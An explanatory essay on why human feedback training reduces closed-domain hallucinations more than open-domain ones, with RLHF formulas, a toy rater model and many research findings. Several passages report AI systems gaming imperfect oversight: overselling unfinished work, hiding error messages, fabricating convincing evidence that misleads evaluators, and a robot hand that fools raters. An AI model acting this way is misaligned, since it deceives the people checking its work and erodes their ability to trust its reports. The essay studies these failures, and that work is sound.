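# Closed-domain and open-domain hallucination under human feedback training

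## What closed-domain and open-domain hallucinations are, and how human feedback training works

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nothing in that procedure requires the result to be true, and models regularly produce fluent but baseless statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers usually train chat models further on human judgements. People compare outputs, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. These raters would presumably mark down a made-up fact if they noticed it, yet models still hallucinate after this training. One explanation is that raters penalize only the errors they can find. This explanation can be tested because some hallucinations are much easier to find than others.

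### Two kinds of hallucination

A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) defines closed-domain and open-domain hallucinations. A closed-domain hallucination occurs when a model is told to use only the information in a given context but "makes up extra information that was not in that context", such as when its summary of an article includes something the article did not. An open-domain hallucination occurs when the model confidently asserts something false about the world without having been given a text to rely on.

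The closed-domain definition covers only added information, but evaluators normally count contradictions too. For example, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) used RAGTruth, a dataset whose annotators marked every span of a model's response that conflicted with the supplied text or lacked support in it.

Faithfulness is agreement with the supplied document, whether or not the document is true, and factuality is agreement with the world. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) states the contrast formally, using $R$ for the reference text and $c$ for a single claim in an answer. $R \models c$ means that the text gives enough evidence for the claim, $R \not\models c$ means that it does not, and $R \models \neg c$ means that the text contradicts the claim.

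An answer fails on faithfulness if $R \not\models c$ for at least one of its claims $c$. It fails on factual correctness if at least one claim is contradicted by $R$ ($R \models \neg c$) or is checkable and untrue. A claim can be unsupported without being contradicted, so an answer can fail on faithfulness and still pass on factual correctness.

The test of factual correctness still depends on the reference, since it counts any contradiction of $R$ as a factual error. This is harmless only when $R$ is true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) gives an example in which a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model, asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage.

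### One invented date, with and without the article

Imagine a short news item:

> The Harlow Street bridge closed on Monday after inspectors found cracks in two of its supports. The city council expects repairs to take six weeks. Buses will cross at Mill Lane until then.

A model summarizes it: "The Harlow Street bridge, which opened in 1931, has closed for six weeks of repairs." Suppose the bridge really opened in 1954.

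A rater can read the item's three sentences and see within seconds that they don't give an opening date, without knowing anything about bridges. A long document would take longer to check. Raters also need some judgement, because a summary may fairly state something that follows from the text without appearing in it. Even then, they need no information beyond the source text and the summary.

Now suppose a user asks when the Harlow Street bridge opened, without supplying an article, and the model answers 1931. The year is plausible, and the rater has no source text to check it against. To catch the error, they have to leave the task, find a council record or a local history, and decide whether to trust it. If they find nothing, they have learned very little, because a date missing from the first page of search results could still be right. With a supplied article, the rater would know that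 a date missing from it was unsupported.

The same difference shows up in how researchers run evaluations. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators judge one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in two rounds. In the faithfulness round, three annotators judged each of 2,500 article-summary pairs using only the article. In the factuality round, annotators could also use Wikipedia and Google Search to judge the 1,869 machine-written summaries in which a hallucination had been marked. One summary mentioned a "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin". Annotators could tell from the article that the name was unsupported, but they needed a search to find out that no such MP existed. OpenAI met the same obstacle when it measured open-domain errors in GPT-4. It started from real outputs flagged as not factual, reviewed them, and wrote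 a correct version only where it could.

### When the addition is true

If the summary instead gave the opening date as 1954, the date would be correct but still absent from the article. Taken literally, the footnote's example makes this a closed-domain hallucination, because the summary is unfaithful to the article even though it is factually correct. A rater who has only the article cannot tell whether 1931 or 1954 is the correct date, since neither appears there. The rater can use the article to easily check whether a claim is supported, but only indirectly to check whether it is true.

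Researchers do not agree on whether a rater should penalize a true detail that is missing from the source. Maynez and colleagues call it a factual hallucination and accept it if it makes for a better summary. Their annotators unanimously marked at least one word as hallucinated in 76.9% of the summaries that BBC journalists had written, mostly because those sentences were introductions to the articles and included their own background information. For example, one article about the London mayoral race never gave the year of the election, and both the journalist and one of the models correctly supplied 2016. But over 90% of what the models added from outside the article was wrong, so a rater who penalized every unsupported detail from summarizers of that generation would nearly always have been penalizing a falsehood.

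Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a strict rule. On their accuracy scale of 1 to 7, a summary that mentioned anything absent from the post could score at most 5. The researchers examined 20 human-written news summaries that labelers had rated at least three points below the article's first three sentences, and found that 10 contained information from outside the article. The labelers could not tell where this information came from and treated it as invented. Training on judgements like these can reduce closed-domain hallucinations partly by removing true background, and a faithfulness score does not distinguish this from removing falsehoods.

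### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

Summarization research has an older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, which are now defined in two ways. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document and extrinsic if it adds material that a reader could not infer from the document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source and extrinsic hallucination as output that cannot be verified from the source. In its example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary stating that the agency rejected the vaccine contains an intrinsic hallucination, while one adding that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one. Both are closed-domain errors because the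 summary departs from its source.

*HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), keeps the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but defines them differently. Intrinsic hallucinations are inconsistent with the input, and extrinsic ones are inconsistent with the model's training data. The paper describes intrinsic errors as generally easy to verify and extrinsic ones as hard, since the relevant text could be anywhere in the training data. Its extrinsic category is close to open-domain hallucination but not identical to it. For example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 might be asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answer Tokyo. The answer is false, because the Paris games had taken place by then, but it agrees with the training data, so *HalluLens* counts it as a failure of factuality and not as a hallucination.

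| Output about the bridge | Kind | 2020 usage | 2025 usage | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary: repairs will take six months | Closed-domain | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | No |
| Summary: it opened in 1931 | Closed-domain | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | No |
| Summary: it opened in 1954 | Closed-domain | Extrinsic, factual | Intrinsic | Yes |
| Answer without an article: it opened in 1931 | Open-domain | Not covered | Extrinsic, unless the training data give that date | No |

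### How feedback training works

In reinforcement learning, a program tries outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes so that high-reward outputs become more likely. Someone normally has to write the rule that assigns the reward, which is hard for a quality like "a good answer". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the rule from people's judgements instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to work that two groups published independently in 2011. Part of its appeal is that a rater can pick the better of two answers without being able to write either.

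*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT and that OpenAI later followed for GPT-4. In the first stage, called supervised fine-tuning, a team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

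Next, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. About a fifth of the prompts were closed-domain, so labelers judged both closed-domain and open-domain outputs. The written instructions for the final evaluations covered both details added to a summary and false claims about the world under the heading "truthful". While labelers were producing the training data, however, the researchers had them prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness.

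The comparisons then train a reward model. This is a copy of the supervised model altered to output a single number, a score for how much a labeler would like a given response. For one pair of outputs per prompt, its training minimizes

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the output the labeler preferred, $y_l$ the one they rejected, and $D$ the set of all comparisons. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over $D$. The score is $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. If the two scores are equal, the reward model gives the labeler's actual choice a probability of one half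 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. (With $K$ outputs per prompt, Ouyang and colleagues average over all the pairs.)

Truth affects the formula only through the labeler's choice. A labeler who notices that 1931 is not in the article and prefers the other summary raises the score of summaries without invented dates, while one who prefers the summary with the date because it looks informative lowers it.

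The last step is reinforcement learning against the reward model, with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward as

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\left[\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$R(x,y)$ is the reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$. The term $\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\phi$, gives to that output, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the supervised model, which stays fixed. The constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the supervised model. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their final models, an output that has become ten times as probable as it was under the supervised model loses about 0.12 points of reward. Averaged over the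 model's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a few stock outputs and keeps it near the sort of text on which the reward model learned to give sensible scores.

A little algebra shows what this does to hallucinations. The model that maximizes the average of $R$ gives two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ the odds

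$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\left(r_\theta(x,y_1)-r_\theta(x,y_2)\right)/\beta}$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is that best model. If the reward model scores a false answer and a true one equally, the exponential is 1 and the odds stay where supervised fine-tuning left them. If the true answer scores just 0.1 higher, then at $\beta = 0.05$ its odds rise about sevenfold. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but the direction holds: feedback training can work hard against an error that the reward model registers even faintly, and has no direct pull on one that it misses.

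Developers vary the training method. Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and learns from the comparisons directly. Most relevant here, OpenAI treated the two kinds of hallucination differently when training GPT-4. For open-domain errors, it collected ChatGPT outputs that users had flagged as not factual, along with additional labeled comparisons. For closed-domain errors, it had GPT-4, rather than a human rater, list the hallucinations in a response, rewrite the response without them, and check the rewrite, repeating up to five times if any remained. OpenAI then added the original and the clean rewrite to the reward model's data as a comparison.

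OpenAI reported that GPT-4 improved more on closed-domain than on open-domain hallucinations. Measurements could show whether feedback training has generally reduced closed-domain hallucinations more. It is harder to determine whether this would be because raters could check the output, since the article that lets a rater catch the 1931 date also contains everything the model needs to write a correct summary.

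## The view that raters suppress only the errors they can check

According to the verification-failure account, feedback training removes the errors that raters catch and leaves the ones they miss. If an answer invents a date, such as 1931, a rater who has the source article will mark it down, but a rater without the article may prefer it to an answer that gives no date. Neither rater wants a false answer, but training rewards the answers they prefer, so it can reward the invented date.

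### The case for it

Stiennon and colleagues gave part of the argument in 2020. They wrote that an inaccurate summary of a news article is "easy to notice" because "one simply has to read the original article". They expected more capable systems to make subtler mistakes and wanted to extend human feedback to tasks whose outputs people can't easily evaluate.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) makes a fuller case, describing several weaknesses of human evaluation, any of which could let a false statement through. Raters may lack information. In one experiment the paper cites, people judged 2D renderings of a robotic hand that had to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead of towards the object, because they couldn't tell the difference. Raters may also fail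 to use information they have, because "limits on time, attention, or care can result in effective partial observability". Some outputs are hard to judge even with plenty of time. And because the reward comes from approval, "models can exploit the difference between what is good and what is evaluated positively", for instance by sounding confident when they are wrong.

These arguments apply to any task, but the bridge question is a good example. The council record isn't on the rater's screen, a rater paid per comparison loses money by looking for it, and stating a year confidently makes the model appear to know the answer.

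Other researchers have made the same argument more recently. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the reward model "a proxy objective of what looks good to humans" in a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024). *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites Casper and colleagues for the claim that optimizing against an imperfect reward model may encourage plausible-sounding responses that satisfy raters but are not faithful. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* extends the argument from facts to whole pieces of work. Its author found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold unfinished work, mostly on large or hard-to-check tasks, and mainly blamed "how grading is done on hard-to-check tasks". The author expects the easily noticed versions of the problem to improve first. These observations come from one user's experience, and the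 explanation is a guess.

### A toy model

The following model is purely illustrative, and its numbers come from no experiment. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt. They are alike except that one contains an invented detail. If the rater doesn't notice the invention, the detail makes the answer more attractive by $a$, measured in log-odds. If the rater does notice, the answer loses $b$. The rater notices with probability $d$. The inventing answer then wins with probability

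$$P = (1-d)\,s(a) + d\,s(a-b)$$

where $s$ is the logistic function, written $\sigma$ in the reward model's loss. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 3$, the inventing answer wins 62% of the time when the rater misses the invention and 8% when the rater sees it. The overall result depends on $d$:

| Chance of noticing ($d$) | Inventing answer wins | Resulting gap in reward score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% | −1.48 |
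| 0.5 | 35% | −0.62 |
| 0.224 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 57% | +0.27 |

The last column is $\log[P/(1-P)]$, the score difference that a reward model would learn if it reproduced these win rates exactly. If $d$ is 0.8 for a summary of a short article and 0.1 for an answer written without an article, raters who dislike the falsehoods they notice equally in both tasks would punish invention in the summary and reward it in the answer. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the odds formula in the previous section implies that a gap of +0.27 would multiply the odds of the answer containing the invention by about 230 at the optimum.

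The switch from punishment to reward comes at

$$d^{*} = \frac{s(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{s(a) - s(a-b)}$$

which is about 0.22 here. A more attractive detail raises the threshold: with $a = 1$ it is 0.38. If $a$ is zero, invention gains nothing even when raters never notice it. And if $b$ is smaller than $a$, invention wins even when raters always notice it, which is how the rival low-weight account would look in this model.

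So the account requires invented detail to be attractive, and some evidence suggests that it is. *FLAME* (2024), a study of how alignment training affects factual accuracy, found that the standard reward often favors longer and more detailed responses, which tends to produce more false claims. The reward models of Stiennon and colleagues had a similar bias. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A reward model can therefore score extra detail more highly than the raters did.

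Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, compared seven models before and after ordinary DPO. The hallucination rate rose in five, including Gemma-2-2B (from 9.8% to 14.2%), and fell in two, including Qwen3-8B (from 42.4% to 30.2%). An AI judge scored the answers, and some of the preference data came from AI models, so this is only loose evidence about human raters. Still, it shows that training on preferences can raise or lower the hallucination rate.

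The toy model also assumes that a rater who misses an invention takes the detail at face value. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied a more general case, in which a rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses by a logistic rule based on expected value. In their example, an assistant installing software can hide its error messages. If the rater assumes that a clean log means success, training rewards the hiding. But the result depends on the rater's belief. Suppose a rater can't check the bridge's opening date and thinks it has a probability $q$ of being invented. The date's expected appeal is then $a - qb$, which is negative when $q$ exceeds $a/b$, or one in six with the numbers above. Beyond that point, the rater marks down both invented and true dates.

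### Closed-domain errors should fall further than open-domain errors

If a supplied document raises $d$, feedback training should remove a larger share of closed-domain errors than of open-domain errors. The account would be weakened if both kinds fell by the same proportion in the same model, or if open-domain errors fell by a larger proportion. The comparison has to use proportions because the two kinds may not be equally common before training.

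Raters can check claims against a document, but they still miss many errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labeled as consistent with their sources and found errors in 128 of them. Across the whole dataset, a search assisted by a language model raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131, so earlier annotation had caught at most 76%. Casper and colleagues cite a worse result from Saunders and colleagues (2022), whose evaluators had unlimited time and still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. Even at $d = 0.5$, though, the toy model penalizes invention.

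Some open-domain errors are also easy to catch. Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of an answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, which many raters could reject from memory. This view therefore predicts the largest gap between errors about short documents and errors about obscure facts.

A reward model can also generalize from the errors that raters caught to the ones they missed. It is trained only on the text and the raters' choices, not on what they noticed. If it can't distinguish the two settings in the toy model, and each supplies half of the comparisons, it will learn an average win rate of 38% for invention and discourage it in both. Raters would then have suppressed open-domain errors that they mostly couldn't see. If only a fifth of the comparisons are closed-domain, about the share of closed-domain prompts in InstructGPT's data, the average is 49% and there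 is almost no pressure in either direction.

Reward models generalize to some extent. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. It also scored the original summary above one with the participants' roles reversed 97.2% of the time. However, it had the source text in these tests. To recognize an invented date without a source, a reward model would need to have learned the correct date or to pick up signs of guessing. An equal fall in closed-domain and open-domain errors would therefore refute the account only if researchers also showed that the reward model had not penalized open-domain falsehoods.

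### Errors that are quick to spot should fall most

Raters are also more likely to notice some closed-domain errors than others. If an article is three sentences long, a rater can easily see that a summary has changed six weeks of bridge repairs to six months. A remark misattributed in a summary of a forty-page report is much harder to catch. The model has the document in both cases, so comparing them partly controls for whether it had the information it needed. It would count against the view if subtle errors that raters missed, and that the reward model had not learned to penalize, fell as much as obvious ones.

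The errors raters catch should also depend on their instructions. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated answers to questions about scholarly papers. Without prompting, only one to three mentioned any given type of hallucination, and one caught an invented citation detail only because it involved the expert's own name. When the experts had a list of error types, five identified invented citation information. Raters may also take shortcuts, such as checking whether a summary copies the source's wording, and training would then favor outputs that pass that check.

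A serious difficulty for this prediction is that errors people spot easily may also be easier for a model to unlearn. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three models on questions about images, with a reward that depended only on whether the response was correct, not on any rater's preference. They had sorted the hallucinations beforehand by giving five volunteers 20 seconds to judge each one. A hallucination was obvious if at least four volunteers judged it correctly. One example was calling a cloudy sky clear. It was elusive if at most two judged it correctly, or if three did but the median response took over 12 seconds. One example was calling a boat wooden when the picture doesn't show the material clearly.

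Training removed 49% to 58% of the models' errors on the obvious items, but only 23% to 36% on the elusive ones. So errors that are quick to spot can fall most even when the reward penalizes every error. The gap would support the verification-failure account only if it were larger under human feedback than under a reward for correct answers.

### Surviving errors should look plausible

If this view is right, the errors that remain after human feedback training should be ones that raters find convincing, partly because training removes the others and partly because it may train the model to produce more persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Finding that the remaining errors are as easy to catch as those made before training would count against the view.

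Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this view in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. Evaluators saw the passage, the model's answer and its argument, and had three minutes to decide whether the answer was correct. They approved 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after RLHF with a reward model trained on evaluations of similar answers. With a reward model trained on general chat preferences, approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The answers became hardly any more accurate.

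These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't simply reflect the removal of easier questions. Both versions of the model made up evidence, but evaluators found the later version's inventions more convincing. In one case it supplied a fabricated quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. If rejecting a wrong answer counts as noticing the error, $d$ fell from 0.59 to 0.35 in the first experiment. In the toy model, that would raise the inventing answer's win rate from 30% to 43%. The result also shows that a supplied document does little to protect against errors if the rater doesn't have time to check it.

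A model's errors can also become harder to spot without feedback from raters. In a study by Pang and colleagues, ten people judging image descriptions detected 70% of one model's hallucinations before training and 60% of those from the version trained only for correctness. The drop could have occurred simply because training removed more of the obvious errors than the subtle ones. If half of a model's errors are obvious and raters catch 80% of them, and half are subtle and raters catch 10%, they catch 45% overall. Removing three quarters of the obvious errors lowers that rate to 24%, although no remaining error has become more persuasive. However, when Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead of a proxy for human approval, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often, so much of the extra persuasiveness in their experiment came from the flawed reward.

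### Open-domain errors should fall once the reward can detect them

A developer can raise $d$ for open-domain questions by giving raters sources or by building a fact check into the reward. In the toy model, raising $d$ from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts the inventing answer's win rate from 57% to 19%, with no change in the model's knowledge or in how much raters dislike a falsehood they notice. Raising $d$ is therefore the most direct test of the account. The account would be weakened if open-domain errors stayed as common even though the reward reliably caught them and the model could avoid them. A model that never learned when the bridge opened can't supply the right year, but it can say that it doesn't know, and the reward has to score that answer above a guess.

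A fall in errors would be ambiguous if the new reward also raised $b$, the penalty for a noticed falsehood. For example, the method of Chaduvula and colleagues swaps preference labels that favored a hallucinated answer over a factual one, but also gives extra weight to pairs in which only one answer is factual. If errors fell after both changes, it could mean that raters had missed the errors or that they had cared too little about them.

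Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, doubt that better rewards are enough. In their formal model, an AI system acts on a mistaken picture of what earns approval, and its own behavior can generate feedback that confirms the mistake. They identify this picture, rather than feedback errors, as the root cause, and argue that increasing a reward or penalty does not steadily make behavior safer. But their derivation of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, requires both imperfect feedback and the mistaken picture, and they treat hallucination as having the same structure.

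## The view that the difference lies in what the model knows

According to the knowledge account, closed-domain hallucinations should be less common because the supplied document contains the necessary information. To summarize the news item about the Harlow Street bridge, a model only has to restate three sentences. If it is asked for the bridge's opening date without the article, it has to recall the date from its training data, which may never have included it.

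This explanation doesn't involve raters, so it predicts a gap between the two kinds of error even in a model without feedback training. The verification-failure account is about how feedback training changes that gap. Both could be right, but they are hard to separate. Obscure facts tend to be both rare in training text and hard for raters to check, so errors that cluster on obscure facts fit either account.

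A larger fall in closed-domain errors doesn't show that raters missed open-domain ones. Raters might catch every false statement of both kinds but dislike "I don't know" just as much. The model could satisfy them in summaries by sticking to the article. But if they asked when a bridge was built and the model had never learned the date, it couldn't satisfy them reliably, so it would keep guessing. Closed-domain errors would then fall further than open-domain ones.

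### Imitation can teach a model to guess

In an April 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder and PPO co-author John Schulman argued that supervised fine-tuning causes hallucination because the people who write the example answers often know things the model doesn't.

Goldberg (2023) set out the argument in an essay on why chat models need reinforcement learning. In this example, a labeler looks up the bridge and writes 1954. If the model already associates the bridge with 1954, training strengthens the link and encourages the model to use information it already has on other questions. If it doesn't, training might make it memorize this one date, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or training might make the model more likely to supply a date for any bridge, whether or not it has learned the date. Developers want training to generalize, but in this case generalizing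 is harmful. They also can't easily remove the harmful examples, because they don't know in advance which facts the model has.

Goldberg applied the argument only to knowledge-seeking queries, which the model must answer from what it learned in training. He distinguished these from text-grounded queries, such as summarizing a supplied document, and creative ones, such as writing a story. He considered supervised training very effective for text-grounded tasks. The labeler and the model have the same document, so a good demonstration needn't rely on information the model lacks.

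Leo Gao had made a similar argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), using the identity

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $x$ is the answer and $h$ is a fact that the labeler had and the model lacks, such as the opening year. The model imitates the labeler best by drawing a value of $h$ from its own expectations and then answering as confidently as someone who had looked it up. If every labeler looked it up, none of them wrote "I don't know", so a perfect imitator would never write it.

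Gao wrote that developers could in theory fix this by giving the model all the information the demonstrator had. For the bridge question, that would mean supplying the article, which turns an open-domain task into a closed-domain one. He thought this was impractical in general because people rely on so much unstated information. If the developers forget to include something, the model guesses without any sign that it is guessing.

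### Why some facts are harder to learn than others

Guessing also has a source in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared generating an answer with the easier job of judging whether an answer is valid. Their judging test consists half of valid responses and half of random errors. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above a set threshold, and otherwise rejects it. Let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ the share of the "is it valid" test that it gets wrong. Then

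$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

For a prompt $c$, $V_c$ is the set of valid responses and $E_c$ is the set of plausible wrong ones. The threshold is $1/\min_c |E_c|$. The term $\delta$, which measures calibration, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and their total probability in the training data. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, so when wrong answers vastly outnumber valid ones, a pretrained model's error rate is at least about twice its misjudgment rate.

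Suppose the training text always gives a date, and a model that has learned nothing about anyone's birthday picks one of 365 dates at random. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the correct ones, and gets half the test wrong. Because it accepts nothing, $\delta$ is zero. The two valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", so the bound is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - 2/364$, or 99.5%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

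A model that always answers "I don't know" also gets half the test wrong but never generates an error. The bound permits this because the model's $\delta$ is 1, since it puts all its probability on an answer that never occurs in the training text. The theorem therefore allows for models that don't hallucinate, but it implies that a model which closely matches its training text will make errors about facts it can't tell from falsehoods, and that later training has to remove those errors.

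The theorem also covers prompts that contain a document, and there the model has a pattern to learn. Copying the date from the text gives the right answer for every bridge, whereas no rule predicts a bridge's opening date from its name. Kalai and colleagues call facts without any such pattern arbitrary. They estimate how many of them a model lacks from how many appear exactly once in its training data, since if many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. In their simplified setting, with a probability of at least 99%,

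$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$ is the share of them whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The figure is approximate. With $\delta$ at zero, the bound is 19% for a billion examples but only 8% for a million.

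*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts birthdays with country capitals, which appear so often that models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles fit this pattern less well, because they are widely repeated by authors, journals and websites, yet models are notorious for inventing them. The paper suggests that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database. A fact can therefore be common in the training data without being reliably available to the model.

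The theory also defines a fact in an unusual way. According to *Innovation* (2026), the framework from which this work grew treats anything that the source of the training documents could contain as a fact. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the training text contains no errors, so a false statement can't have come from it.

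### What happens when training adds unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the imitation argument on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). Before fine-tuning, they gave the model 170 attempts at each question. They counted a fact as unknown if every attempt failed, which happened for 36% of the facts in their dataset. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of the same size but with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model had no document to consult, so they treated lower accuracy as more hallucination.

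The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at peak performance on held-out questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. When they continued for 50 passes, until the model had learned the whole set, the unknown facts did a lot of harm. Across all the runs, a simple regression explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

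$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

$K$ is the share of the training set made up of questions about known facts that the model had learned to answer, and $U$ is the same share for unknown facts. The damage extended to the facts that the model had known best. After fine-tuning only on unknown facts, the model answered 95.6% of questions about these best-known facts correctly if training stopped early, but 55.8% if training ran to the end.

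This supports Schulman's mechanism but also suggests that developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping early. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), however, found harm after only three passes over the training data in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major, and taught some of these facts to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, through further pretraining. Then they fine-tuned it to answer questions. When all the fine-tuning questions of one kind, such as those about majors, were about unknown people, accuracy on the same kind of question about known people fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of question, including real-world ones.

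Even a few unknown facts did considerable harm when the training set had no known facts of the same kind. The researchers traced the errors to the model's attention weights, which control how much each part of the input influences the next word. Training on unknown facts lowered the weights on the person's name, so the answer depended more on the surrounding wording. Adding a small amount of known data near the end of training restored the weights and removed much of the problem.

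Kang, Wallace and colleagues showed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) that training examples also shape what a model guesses. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On familiar test questions, the model still favored the right letter. The less familiar the question, the closer the model's answers came to an even split between B and C.

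In a second experiment, with trivia questions, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know". The model then gave this answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen training questions, the model gave it about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar test questions.

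Gekhman and colleagues also tried relabeling. With half of the training facts unknown and training stopped early, their model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. After relabeling, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, while right answers fell from 43% to 36%. A model that lacks a fact can therefore learn either to guess or to abstain, depending on its training examples, though learning to abstain also reduces the number of correct answers it gives.

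### Errors with the document in front of the model

Having the information is not enough to keep a model from often making errors about a supplied document. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, observed that systems generating text from a source often contradict it. The models that Maynez and colleagues tested on BBC articles also often hallucinated.

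Schulman's mechanism may explain some of these errors. A model trained to imitate the BBC journalists' summaries, which include background from outside the article, can learn to add a name or a year that a journalist knew but the model doesn't. Goldberg's distinction is less sharp than it looks, because a summary that includes such background is partly an answer to a knowledge-seeking query.

Other errors don't involve missing information. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and models from other companies gave answers as high as 7. The researchers attributed the errors to models representing text as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

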